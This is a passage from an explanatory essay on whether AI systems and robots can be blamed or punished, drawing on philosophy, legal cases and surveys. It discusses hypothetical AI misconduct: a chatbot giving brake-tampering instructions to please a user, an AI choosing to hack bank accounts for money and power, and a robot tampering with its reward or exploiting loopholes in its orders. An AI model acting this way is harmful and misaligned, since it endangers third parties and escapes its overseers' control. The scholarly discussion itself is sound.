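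Even if blaming a machine cannot hurt it, that does not make the machine guilty. Graham observes that it would not be unfair to express anger at someone who is completely indifferent to others' disapproval, even if they have done nothing wrong. Carlsson concludes from this that fairness cannot determine who is blameworthy. Likewise, a user who shouts at an unfeeling chatbot does not treat it unfairly, whether or not it deserves the shouting.

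### Blame that does not call for suffering

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains blame without appealing to guilt or suffering. In Carlsson's summary, Scanlon holds that to blame someone is to change the intentions and expectations that make up one's relationship with them. A man who learns that his friend helped to sabotage somebody's brakes may stop confiding in him and stop lending him his car, and he can do so without wanting the friend to suffer.

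Erin Kelly describes similar responses in *What is an excuse* (2018). People who blame someone may ask for an explanation or an apology, expect less of that person in future, or end the relationship. They may also try to make the wrongdoer feel guilty, but Kelly thinks this can be a step towards improving his character. People can respond in all these ways without believing that justice requires the wrongdoer to suffer.

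People could treat the unfeeling helper in most of these ways. They could ask it why it gave the man the instructions and get an accurate answer, and they could stop trusting it with other requests. People also stop trusting a ladder that has slipped, but they don't blame it, because a ladder has no attitude towards anyone. The helper showed an attitude towards the neighbour when it considered his safety and gave it less weight than a user's satisfaction. The relationship account therefore requires the helper to have attitudes, but not feelings.

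It also requires a relationship that the helper could damage, and the neighbour had never dealt with the helper. One possible answer is that any two beings who understand moral reasons owe each other some consideration, so the helper wronged the neighbour by giving him too little. But if the helper has no interests of its own, the neighbour may owe it nothing, which would make the relationship strangely one-sided.

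Carlsson has a different objection to Scanlon's account. Following the philosopher Derk Pereboom, he points out that even someone who doubts free will can agree that bad conduct reveals attitudes that damage relationships, while denying that anyone deserves to suffer for it. So showing that the helper is blameworthy in Scanlon's sense is fairly easy, but it would not satisfy a retributivist, because this kind of blameworthiness does not entail deserving punishment.

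Matthew Talbert thinks that blame can be a form of protest. A victim may have no hope of changing a committed racist or a psychopath, but blame can still be a "defiant declaration" of the victim's moral standing, and it can matter to other people who have suffered in the same way. On this view, the neighbour could protest against the helper whether or not the helper could feel anything. But Carlsson replies that people can have reason to assert their standing against someone who is not blameworthy. The neighbour might have just as much reason to protest if the chatbot had understood nothing. So the reasons for protest may justify denouncing a machine without establishing that it is guilty.

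### A company's equivalent of guilt

These arguments rest on the assumption that something without feelings can understand moral reasons, which the philosopher Paul Russell gives us reason to doubt. He compares people who lack moral feelings to people who cannot feel fear when they are in danger. People without moral feelings may grasp in theory that they have done something wrong, but this knowledge does not hold their attention or guide their conduct as it would for others. If he is right, the unfeeling helper only knows the words people use about right and wrong.

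Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, take up this doubt for companies, which many philosophers regard as agents but few think have feelings. On their account, guilt keeps a person's attention on the wrong she did when other concerns compete for it. It also motivates her to make amends because of what she did, not merely to avoid a penalty. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company's procedures can serve both functions.

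Their example is Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer that a competitor accuses of polluting a river. The board reviews the evidence and votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and begins an expensive cleanup of the river. Its policy is to apologise and compensate when it has caused harm, even at some cost to itself. All this could happen even if every employee privately believed that the accusation was false. The employees would be carrying out Acme's commitments, just as they carry out its plans to make money.

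This does not yet answer Carlsson, who holds that guilt must be painful. Björnsson and Hess deny that a responsible agent must be able to feel pain. They add that pain matters to an angry victim because it disrupts the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer wants to avoid it. When a company decides that its values were wrong, its new values clash with its old habits and plans, and it is motivated to end the conflict. This conflict is also disruptive and unwanted, so Björnsson and Hess think it can satisfy the victim's wish for retribution just as well as pain can.

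This last claim is doubtful. Much of the disruption at Acme would affect people, such as the managers it reprimands and the staff who have to change how they work. When we feel that Acme has suffered for the pollution, we may be thinking of these people. The helper has no employees, so a clash between its values and its habits would not trouble anyone.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen, whom Carlsson quotes, describes a wrongdoer who responds to blame by cheerfully and sincerely promising to do better, without a hint of remorse. Rosen thinks this frustrates a desire that is part of the victim's resentment. Many people have had a similar response from a chatbot that made a mistake. A chatbot's apology also leaves its weights unchanged, so the next user may get the same instructions. The helper would have an equivalent of guilt like Acme's only if recognising that it had done wrong changed how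 it behaved towards other people.

Björnsson and Hess argue that if a company can have its own equivalents of beliefs and desires, then by the same kind of argument it can have an equivalent of guilt. They acknowledge that a reader who finds corporate guilt absurd may instead reject the idea that companies are agents at all. The same choice arises for machines. Someone who thinks a machine's internal state is a belief if it plays the right functional role needs a reason to require more for guilt.

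Björnsson and Hess also deny that their argument makes companies moral patients, meaning beings whose own interests matter morally. If agents need not be patients, the helper could have duties to the neighbour even if nobody had duties to the helper. They mention that increasingly sophisticated AI systems raise the same issue, but do not try to settle it.

### Frustrating a machine's goals

Sparrow briefly considers a way of punishing machines without hurting them. He expects any robot intelligent enough to count as autonomous to have internal states that work like desires, and suggests that frustrating these might punish it. He drops the idea because he thinks punishment requires suffering.

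Even if punishment does not require suffering, frustrating a machine's goals can take the place of suffering only if failure is bad for the machine. A chess program that loses has failed at the only thing it aims for, but nobody thinks its opponent has harmed it. Some philosophers hold that it is bad for people not to get what they want, even if they never find out. On this view, a woman whose husband deceives her for forty years has a worse life than she believes, although she is happy. Anyone who accepts this, and thinks that a machine's goals are desires in the same sense, can say that frustrating those goals harms the machine, which would meet Thomsen's version of the hard treatment condition.

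But if frustrating a machine's goals harms it, people have a reason not to frustrate them without justification. The machine would then be a moral patient, and Sparrow's dilemma would return, because an army or a company could no longer treat the machine as expendable.

Zając avoids this problem by not claiming that frustration would be punishment. He argues that people can achieve every aim of punishment except retribution with a machine that feels nothing. They can incapacitate a robot by switching it off or destroying it, and rehabilitate it by reprogramming or retraining it, although some systems may be so opaque that retiring them is the only acceptable choice. Deterrence is harder because in humans it relies on unpleasant experiences such as pain, shame and loneliness, but Zając argues that threatening a robot's goals can have the same effect.

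Zając imagines a combat robot ordered to clear a house of armed enemies. If its orders also forbid killing unarmed people, and the robot understands them, it has no motive to kill one, because it would then fail its mission. Zając calls this prevention. If the orders allow up to three such deaths, the robot has a reason to avoid each one, because it may need the allowance later. The commander could instead tell the robot that if it kills any unarmed person, there is a 90% chance that a reviewer will declare the mission a failure. Killing would then leave it with at most a 10% chance of success, so it would hold back as long as it expected to do better than that without killing.

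These incentives have flaws, some of which Zając points out himself. Suppose the house has four rooms with three civilians in each, and the robot has cleared three rooms without killing any of them. Under the order that allows three deaths, it could throw grenades into the last room. Zając proposes that people revise the orders as the mission goes on. A robot that seeks a reviewer's approval might also find a way to tamper with the reward, although he does not think this would be a serious danger with the machines he has in mind. He also admits that his method would not work on simpler machines that cannot tell armed people from unarmed ones. Like grenades, these machines cannot be deterred, and the commanders who use them are to blame for what they do.

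Zając concedes that people cannot take retribution on a machine that cannot suffer, though he notes that some may disagree. He thinks this matters little, since we should be glad if we could deter, reform and incapacitate offenders without making anyone suffer. Governments also give up retribution when they grant immunity to end a war or persuade a dictator to give up power. But people usually regard such amnesties as a sacrifice of justice for the sake of peace, which suggests that retribution has some value.

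His argument is about what society would lose if it could not punish robots, and it leaves open whether the unfeeling helper is guilty. Using his method to stop the helper from assisting with crimes would be useful, but the method works by changing what the helper has reason to do next, and the neighbour's complaint is about what it has already done.

Cogley goes further and argues that some future robots will deserve blame. Any robot that works among people will make mistakes, so it will need a way to learn from their criticism. He calls the state that would make this possible "machine guilt". A robot with machine guilt can represent that an action was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations change how it evaluates its options. Cogley supposes that the robot feels no pain and that its moral abilities cover only the work it was designed for, so a military robot might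 recognise a surrender but be unable to judge a case of plagiarism.

He then argues that blame serves partly to mark an action as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge this. A robot with machine guilt can act wrongly, admit the fault and tell people that it is changing. Blame can serve these functions for such a robot, so he concludes that the robot deserves blame when it does wrong.

Cogley accepts that punishment, strictly speaking, must harm the offender, so he uses the term "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. In his view, punishment* could deter, restore trust, and teach other robots and people what not to do. Destroying a robot cannot teach that robot anything, but Cogley thinks engineers should design robots to learn from what happens to others. People might also find it natural to hold robots accountable. He cites an experiment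 in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that players had found only five of the seven items they needed to win. Afterwards, 65% of the players attributed some accountability to Robovie, and none attributed any to a vending machine. But people can blame a robot for a wrong score without thinking that it deserves to be destroyed.

Cogley argues that we might want punishment to hurt for two reasons. The pain of guilt may help human offenders improve, in which case robots that improve without it do not need it. Or we may simply enjoy making wrongdoers suffer, in which case we should give up the wish. Carlsson and Clarke give a reason that Cogley leaves out. They think the pain of guilt is good in itself, because it is how a wrongdoer recognises her fault and shows that she cares about it. A victim who wants this is not trying to enjoy the wrongdoer's suffering or to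 improve her, and machine guilt would not provide what the victim wants.

Cogley also admits that engineers could design robots to correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. Nobody would then need to punish these robots, although he thinks they would still deserve it. Such robots would satisfy anyone who cares only about preventing future crimes.

### Guilty but beyond punishment

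The disagreement comes down to three claims about the unfeeling helper, which cannot all be true:

1. The helper is guilty of assisting with the crime.
2. Nothing that anyone could do to the helper would be punishment.
3. It must be possible to imagine punishing anyone who is guilty, as they are.

Sparrow denies that the helper is guilty, so he must also acquit the poisoner. Cogley comes close to saying that punishment is possible, because he thinks punishment* gives us everything worth wanting from punishment. Scanlon's account doesn't require that we be able to imagine punishing the guilty, since it explains guilt by what an agent's conduct shows about its attitudes. Philosophers who think that people can deserve a feeling they cannot have can also reject this requirement. The dead murderer and the immune diplomat do not refute it, because we can imagine punishing both of them as they were.

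If guilt depends only on what an agent understood and chose, we can therefore coherently say that the helper is guilty but that nobody can punish it. This position is awkward for a retributivist who thinks the guilty deserve to suffer, because she must say that the helper deserves suffering it cannot undergo. She could say instead that its guilt does not make it deserve punishment, but then she has to explain why a human friend who gave the same instructions with the same understanding deserves prison. The friend's capacity to suffer explains why prison would punish him, but not why he deserves it and the helper does not.

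One can also coherently hold that the helper is innocent and that its developer should restrict it anyway. Health authorities quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and incapacitating a machine does not require guilt either. But someone who acquits the helper because it cannot suffer has no grounds for asking a court to condemn it so that the neighbour feels better. That would be moral scapegoating, which means satisfying the wish to punish by blaming someone or something that does not deserve it.

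If the helper is guilty, the neighbour does not face a retribution gap in Danaher's sense. Both the man and the machine are culprits, but only the man could be punished.

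## Danaher's retribution gap, and a survey that tested it

In 2015 a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and some people called the death the first robot homicide. Danaher cites it as a sign that machines will cause increasing harm in everyday life. Sparrow asked whether an army may use a weapon that leaves nobody responsible for its killings. Danaher, who does not object to robots, asks what happens when a robot causes a death and people demand punishment, but nobody deserves to be punished.

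The German case fits his argument only loosely, because the argument concerns machines that can do a good deal without human input. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground can do nothing without it, a landmine can only explode when something presses on it, and a self-driving car can do much more. A factory robot that repeats a programmed movement is closer to the landmine than to the car. If such a robot kills someone and anyone is to blame, it is probably a person who was careless.

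### The argument in six steps

In plain words, Danaher argues as follows:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to blame and punish it, or someone responsible for it. Many philosophers think they are right to want this.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more harmful outcomes.
3. People will therefore want to blame and punish robots, or their makers and programmers.
4. But neither the robots nor these people will deserve it.
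5. If people are looking for someone who deserves punishment and there is no such person, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore produce retribution gaps.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about what people want and predictions about what machines will do. Step 1 also mentions philosophers who approve of retribution, but only to report their view. Step 4 is the only one about what anyone deserves. Step 5 compares the wish to punish with what is deserved, and step 6 is the conclusion. Psychologists can test whether people want to punish robots, but no survey could establish step 4, because the public may be wrong about who deserves punishment.

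Danaher offers three kinds of evidence that people are retributive by nature. People readily see events as the work of an agent, even when no agent was involved. All known societies punish, and in experiments people will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's rules. People also tend to punish according to desert. In studies by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, participants matched punishments to the seriousness of the wrong and the blameworthiness of the wrongdoer. Some who said they favoured deterrence still punished according to desert.

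The last finding creates a difficulty for Danaher's argument. If people care how blameworthy an offender is, they should stop wanting to punish a robot once they learn that it isn't blameworthy at all, and there would be no retribution gap. His argument works only if people still want to punish the machine when they recognise that it did not know what it was doing.

Step 2 is easier to defend. Danaher accepts that robots may be safer than people, but even a small risk adds up if robots do many things. It is also hard to teach a machine moral rules, since people disagree about the rules and most rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance.

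For step 4, he has to rule out both the machine and its makers. He too doubts that programs can be culpable. Chess programs do not play by thinking like human players, and a program could pursue a goal very effectively without being sensitive to moral reasons. The chess example fits current chatbots less well, because they can explain what a request is for and why it would be wrong to help, although an explanation does not prove an intention behind it.

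Like Matthias and Sparrow, Danaher excuses the makers because they cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do. Even if they were somewhat careless, a large team will have shared the work, so each member deserves only a little blame, far less than seems fitting for a death. He rejects the reply that it is reckless to build any machine that could do serious harm on its own. We do not treat the makers of other useful products this way, he argues, and it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected.

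### Why money is easier to provide

People harmed by robots may also have trouble getting compensation. To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and many courts ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The maker of a learning machine can often argue that the harm was not foreseeable.

Legislators can solve this by changing the liability rules. Besides strict liability and public insurance, Danaher mentions vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work and could make companies pay for harm their robots cause. These solutions work because a payment is just as useful to the victim whoever makes it.

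Victims care who bears retributive punishment. Danaher cites the 2008 financial crisis, after which many people were not satisfied when banks paid fines and demanded that individual bankers be punished. If those fines were not enough, a payment from an insurance fund is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants to see a wrongdoer punished.

### Whether a retributivist should worry

According to retributivism, justice fails when someone who deserves punishment escapes it. If nobody deserves punishment for a death, a retributivist can say that there is no gap. Danaher concedes this, but he thinks the unsatisfied wish to punish should still worry retributivists, because frustrated people may punish someone innocent.

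The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld argued in 2020 that retributive intuitions do not justify punishment in a retribution gap, and that people can and should control them. His is a debunking argument, meaning that it explains where an intuition comes from in a way that gives us no reason to trust it. Some of Danaher's own evidence could support this argument. If people see agents where there are none and find punishing pleasant, their feeling that someone must be punished for a death may come more from these tendencies than from the facts of the death.

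Kraaijeveld's argument might also discredit our intuitions about punishing human murderers, since they have the same origin. Kraaijeveld's critics could say that the intuitions are reliable when there is a culprit and mistaken when there is none, so errors about robots would not discredit them in cases of murder. Both sides would advise resisting the wish to punish robots, though a dead worker's family would find this harder than a regulator would.

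### Blaming the robot instead

People may blame the robot and be satisfied. In the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, the hotel owner Basil Fawlty shouts at his car and beats it with a branch after it breaks down while he is fetching dinner for his guests. If people respond to robots the same way, they will have a target for their desire for retribution.

Danaher replies first that how much people blame a robot depends on features that have nothing to do with whether it is culpable. In one experiment people blamed a robot less if it explained what it was doing, and in another they held robots less responsible the less human they looked. Manufacturers have little reason to make cars or military drones look human, so many harmful machines might not attract enough blame to satisfy people's desire for retribution. If a robot did attract enough blame, people would only have tricked themselves into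 thinking it deserved punishment. Danaher worries most that companies might make robots easy to blame so that nobody blames the companies.

His point about appearance has less force for chatbots, which have no face, but a chatbot talks like a person and may apologise like one. Companies also have commercial reasons to make chatbots pleasant to talk to, so they could unintentionally make a product that is easy to blame.

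### Making managers answer for robots

Another proposal is to treat a robot's makers like military commanders, who can be responsible for crimes that their troops commit. Under this rule, the senior managers of a company that released a robot would be responsible for what it did. Like Champagne and Tonkens's general, they would know this in advance and have a strong reason to take precautions, such as building in an off switch. Unlike the general, they would become responsible without signing anything, just by entering the business.

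Danaher answers with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States tried and executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people think he did not deserve his punishment, and later versions of the doctrine were less strict. With robots, a strict rule could likewise send managers to prison for things they could not have known about, while a lenient rule would excuse them and leave the gap open.

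Danaher also fears that a strict rule would discourage useful inventions, such as self-driving cars that could reduce road deaths. The rule would also be hard to apply to robots developed by loosely connected groups, because they may have no managers.

The Yamashita objection is weaker when managers know about a danger and do nothing. Unlike a general who has lost contact with his troops, managers who release a chatbot after their staff report that it often explains how to tamper with brakes can be blamed without any special doctrine.

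### Three consequences

Danaher thinks moral scapegoating becomes more likely when people cannot find anyone who deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, distinguish two forms this could take. People may misplace blame by accident, either by blaming a careful programmer or by blaming a robot and letting a careless programmer off. Or companies may deliberately direct blame towards their machines. Ungless and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from its chatbot's statements, but the ruling held it as responsible for them as for its website's content. People can also blame machines without a company's encouragement, as when some blamed the chatbot Grok in January 2026 for sexualised images that users had requested.

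The second consequence is that people may lose trust in the law. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and others argue that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about which acts deserve punishment, and that a legal system that ignores those intuitions will lose respect. Some people might then take justice into their own hands.

The third is that people may become more willing to listen to opponents of retribution. If courts keep handling deaths for which nobody deserves punishment, the public may become more interested in preventing harm than in giving wrongdoers what they deserve. Danaher calls this a strategic opening for reformers.

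The second and third consequences depend on different assumptions about how much people's intuitions about punishment can change. Trust in the law is most at risk if they hardly change, while reformers need them to change. Danaher recognises that scholars disagree about this, and says that how much each consequence matters depends on one's theory of punishment. The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that a conflict between intuitions and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions, which nobody has yet shown that robots have done.

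### What the survey asked

In 2019 researchers in South Korea tested whether people want to punish machines. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers of 3,315 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Each participant read about one offence, with the offender randomly assigned to be an AI program, a robot or a human. The offender was either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. *Explaining the Punishment Gap of AI and Robots* (Lima, Jeon and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the offences in detail. They came from medicine and war. In one medical case, a doctor prescribes an injection with the wrong dose and the patient dies. In the other, a doctor sends a sick patient home, and the patient suffers permanent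 brain damage. In one war case, a soldier shoots an unarmed couple at close range. In the other, a soldier kills 16 unarmed women and children and reports them as enemy fighters. All four were real cases with human offenders, and the researchers replaced the human with a machine for the AI and robot versions. The war cases used only robots and humans.

Participants rated how responsible the offender was, how aware it was of the consequences, and how much it should be punished, on a scale of 0 (not at all), 1 (a little), 2 (some) and 3 (very). They answered the same questions about others who might be liable, such as the machine's manufacturer or the human doctor's employer.

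Respondents whose offender was a machine also rated their agreement with statements about punishing machines, from −2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly agree). Because the scales differ, these ratings are not comparable with the ratings of punishment.

| Question | Scale | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible was the offender? | 0 to 3 | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How aware was it of the consequences? | 0 to 3 | 0.54 | 1.92 |
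| How much should it be punished? | 0 to 3 | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Would punishment work as retribution? | −2 to +2 | −0.89 | not asked |
| Would it deter the offender? | −2 to +2 | −0.75 | not asked |
| Could the offender reform? | −2 to +2 | +0.55 | not asked |

### What the answers show

On average, participants wanted to punish machines between "a little" and "some", and humans between "some" and "very". Answers about machines varied widely. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 1.28, and the largest possible on this scale is about 1.5. Many participants wanted no punishment for the machine, although Lima and colleagues say that most wanted to punish it to some degree.

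Participants rated the machines as barely aware of what they were doing, yet many still wanted to punish them. The wish to punish therefore weakens but does not disappear when people doubt that the offender understood its act. This resolves the difficulty with Danaher's evidence and supports steps 1 and 3 of his argument.

The results also support his guess that people would look to the humans behind a robot before the robot itself. In the earlier version of the paper, participants assigned manufacturers, owners, programmers and supervisors between 0.42 and 0.50 points more punishment than they assigned the machine. Human supervision lowered the punishment for the machine by about a quarter of a point and raised it for the supervisor. The survey cannot show that these people did not deserve punishment, so it does not change the case for step 4. Participants apparently disagreed with step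 4, since they thought several people were suitable to punish.

The statements about the purposes of punishment measured less than the table suggests. For retribution, participants had to say whether a robot or AI program "can suffer as retribution". They mostly denied it, as Sparrow would, but someone can deny that a robot suffers and still find it satisfying to see the robot destroyed. For deterrence, the statement was that the machine "is susceptible to punishment", which leaves out the possibility of deterring other machines or their makers. For reform, it was that the machine can learn from its mistakes, which it might do without any punishment. The survey therefore shows that people doubt machines can suffer and believe machines can improve, but it did not test whether punishing a machine would satisfy victims, the subject of step 5.

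Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish machines mainly to reform them, but their own results are evidence against this. Participants tended to want more punishment if they thought it would work as retribution (a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or deterrence (0.34). Whether they thought a machine could learn from its mistakes was essentially unrelated to how much they wanted to punish it (−0.02).

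Participants also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a court could take as compensation, or have physical independence (−0.55), which the researchers treat as a precondition of criminal punishment. Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines but would not accept the legal changes that would make punishment possible.

The researchers advertised the survey under the title "How Would You Punish These Offenders?", which presupposes that the offenders deserve punishment. This may have raised the ratings for both machines and humans. The participants were younger and more often liberal than the US population, but the researchers found similar results in a more representative sample of 244 people.

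### Since the arrival of chatbots

Few of the 2019 participants would have talked to anything like today's chatbots. By June 2026 almost half of US adults said they had used one, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Studies since 2019 have mostly measured blame or legal fault, which can lead to a wish to punish but differ from it.

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others read that it was an AI system that made its own decisions. They thought the bombing about equally wrong in both cases. So people do not seem to regard an atrocity by a machine as a mere accident,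 which is a reason to expect them to look for someone to blame.

None of these crimes began with a request for the harm itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how much a request changes blame. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, then rated how much they blamed the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

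| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Money, with no method specified | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither; the AI chose to seek money and power | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants mostly blamed the user when the AI only did what the user told it to do, and mostly blamed the AI when it chose the criminal method itself. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference.

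The obedient AI scored 47.4, slightly less than the user who asked for nothing criminal. Participants seem to have given scores of nearly 50 even to someone who had done little or nothing wrong, so the AI's score is weak evidence that people think an AI system deserves much blame for complying. It is better evidence that compliance reduces blame, since the AI scored about 26 points higher when it chose the method.

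Carro and Lagnado also found that when the developer was mentioned, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the crime, but did not see the AI as less of one. If blame follows the same pattern, a company that admits its part may reduce the blame on the man who asked about the brakes, but not the blame on the chatbot. This would be an odd result for the neighbour, since the man is the only one who certainly deserves blame.

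### Where the blame goes when a machine cannot take it

A court cannot assign fault to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. To study where people put the blame instead, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US participants to act as jurors in cases where an AI system had caused accidental harm, such as deleting a business's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had deployed it. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

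In the first round, 36% of the jurors assigned the AI system some fault in at least one case. These jurors were not much more likely than the others to think the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel. Both correlations were below 0.13 and could easily be due to chance. Some jurors treated the AI as fairly independent of the company, while others thought it had done wrong but the company should have taught it better.

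Three jurors who began with identical answers about a leaked manuscript show how differently people reassigned the AI's share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's 15% to the company. Juror B spread it among the three parties in proportion to their existing shares of fault. Juror C reduced the company's share and blamed the victim more than twice as much as before.

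In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This count includes people like juror B, who only rescaled their answers. If we leave them out, 26 of 95 answers still gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share. The first count is right if a company should answer for everything its AI system does, as an employer usually answers for an employee. Otherwise, the second is fairer.

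The study had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some jurors may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. Still, the results suggest a form of scapegoating that Danaher did not discuss. He feared that people would blame robots, programmers or managers who did not deserve it. The jurors sometimes blamed the person who had been harmed, and in many US states a victim who is partly at fault receives less compensation, or none. But these were civil claims over accidents, and people may be less willing to shift blame to the victim of a crime.

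### What would satisfy victims

Ungless and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, law and robotics and found very little about how people would want an AI system to be punished. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims and the public remain dissatisfied whatever the law does. Unlike Danaher's gap, it does not depend on whether anyone deserves punishment. A victim who is angry at the machine could remain dissatisfied even after a court convicts a guilty engineer.

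They take this possibility from the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If she is right, punishing the developer instead of the machine may be practical but will not always satisfy victims. Nobody seems to have tested this psychological claim directly. The 2019 survey gives some reason to doubt it, since participants wanted to punish the people behind the machine more than the machine itself.

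People may also treat machines differently from how they say machines can be treated. In a 2004 experiment, people who discovered that a computer program had given them an unfair share of some money gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less. They recognised only later that money meant nothing to it. Their behaviour was retributive, whereas participants in the 2019 survey said that machines cannot suffer retribution.

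Experiments of this kind are hard to design. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could pay to punish someone who had behaved selfishly after getting advice from an AI system or a human, but they could not punish the adviser. One reason was that a fine for an AI adviser has no obvious meaning, since people treat a machine differently depending on how the experimenters set up its winnings.

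Legal scholars have suggested deleting AI systems as an equivalent of execution, or using them for the public good as an equivalent of community service. Ungless and colleagues doubt that the public would see deletion as harm. In a study of a sociable robot, people hesitated to switch it off only if it objected and said it was afraid of the dark. This suggests that a punishment would satisfy people more if the machine appeared to mind it.

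The earlier version of the 2019 survey suggests that if engineers could give machines some visible pain, and people saw them suffer, this might partly close the retribution gap. It compares this to the public hanging of animals centuries ago, which satisfied a demand for retribution although the animals did not know they had committed a crime. But a machine that only acted as if it were in pain would satisfy people by deceiving them, which is Danaher's objection to relying on our tendency to treat machines as people. If the pain were real, the engineers would have created a being that can suffer so that the public could watch it suffer.

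Ungless and colleagues give more weight to condemnation. They argue that the release of emotion matters to victims, and that punishing an AI system could show its developers what standard the public expects, though some philosophers dismiss blaming a machine as futile because nobody is there to hear it. They also warn that cruelty to a machine people think of as female, such as many voice assistants, could encourage contempt for women, and that holding a machine to account might make people think it more capable than it is.

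A retribution gap would be easier to deal with if the victim could be satisfied by something other than punishing the machine. An apology or an attempt to put things right sometimes reduces the wish to punish. Lima and colleagues ask whether punishing the manufacturer would make people less eager to punish the machine, but their survey did not test this. Similarly, when a chatbot complies with a criminal's request, a court can usually punish the criminal, but it is not known whether that would satisfy the victim.

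## The shopping bot that Swiss police seized: can criminal law sentence a machine?

A court could punish a machine only if the law had some way to convict and sentence it. In January 2015, some people thought this had begun to happen when authorities in the Swiss city of St. Gallen seized a program that had bought ecstasy.

The Random Darknet Shopper was an art project by Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work under the name !Mediengruppe Bitnik. It had $100 in bitcoins to spend each week on the darknet, a part of the internet people reach through software that hides their identity. As The World (2015) reported, it chose an item at random from the marketplace Agora, paid for it and had it mailed to a gallery in St. Gallen, which put it on display. The purchases included trainers, cigarettes, a Louis Vuitton handbag and the *Lord of the Rings* books, but also a set of fire brigade master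 keys and a fake scan of a Hungarian passport. The sixth order, according to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021), was ten ecstasy pills from Germany.

On 12 January, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office seized and sealed the whole work. The office said it wanted to destroy the drugs to protect third parties, as quoted in Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015). The pills tested positive for MDMA, and the authorities destroyed them. Three months later they returned everything else, including the bot, as Gorton (2015) reported in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*.

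According to Vice, the artists had spent those months expecting to be charged with drug possession, but the prosecutor dropped the case. He reasoned that possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable way to start a public debate, and that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting it. In *Robot seized and released after buying ecstasy online*, Geere quotes a police spokesperson who gave a simpler reason, that the pills were safe in the exhibition and the artists never intended to sell or take them. The artists announced that the authorities had cleared both them and the bot of all charges, but neither had been charged. The bot later shopped again for exhibitions in London and Ljubljana.

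### Was the seizure a punishment?

Kunsthaus Zurich describes the seizure as the first arrest of a robot for an illegal act. But *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) mentions that American police confiscated a robot in 1982 and considered citing its owner for advertising without a permit. In both cases the authorities asked whether a person had broken the law, and they later returned the machine.

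The seizure in St. Gallen clearly met only one of the six conditions of punishment, the one about authority, since a prosecutor acts for the legal system that bans ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch point out that Hart's definition of punishment requires a conviction, so taking property before a trial does not count. Nobody convicted or even accused the bot. The seizure was deliberate, but its purpose was to get rid of dangerous pills, and it would have succeeded even if it had burdened nobody. It expressed no condemnation of the bot, and the prosecutor ended up defending the exhibition. Nor was it hard treatment, because the show was already over and a program that picks items at random has no preferences that a few months in storage could frustrate. The authorities treated the bot much as they treated the trainers, as part of an exhibit that contained drugs.

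Medieval law came closer to blaming objects. In England under Edward I, if a man fell from a tree, the tree became a "deodand", an accursed thing that its owner forfeited to God. The Swiss prosecutor did not need to treat the bot this way, because the artists were available to blame. They had sent a bot that bought at random to a market that sold drugs, so they could expect it to buy some eventually. Abbott and Sarch note that if the case had arisen in the United States, prosecutors could have charged the people who supplied the bitcoins and hosted the exhibition. There was no retribution gap, since the purchase had no victim who wanted revenge, and any culprit was human.

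### Hallevy's three models

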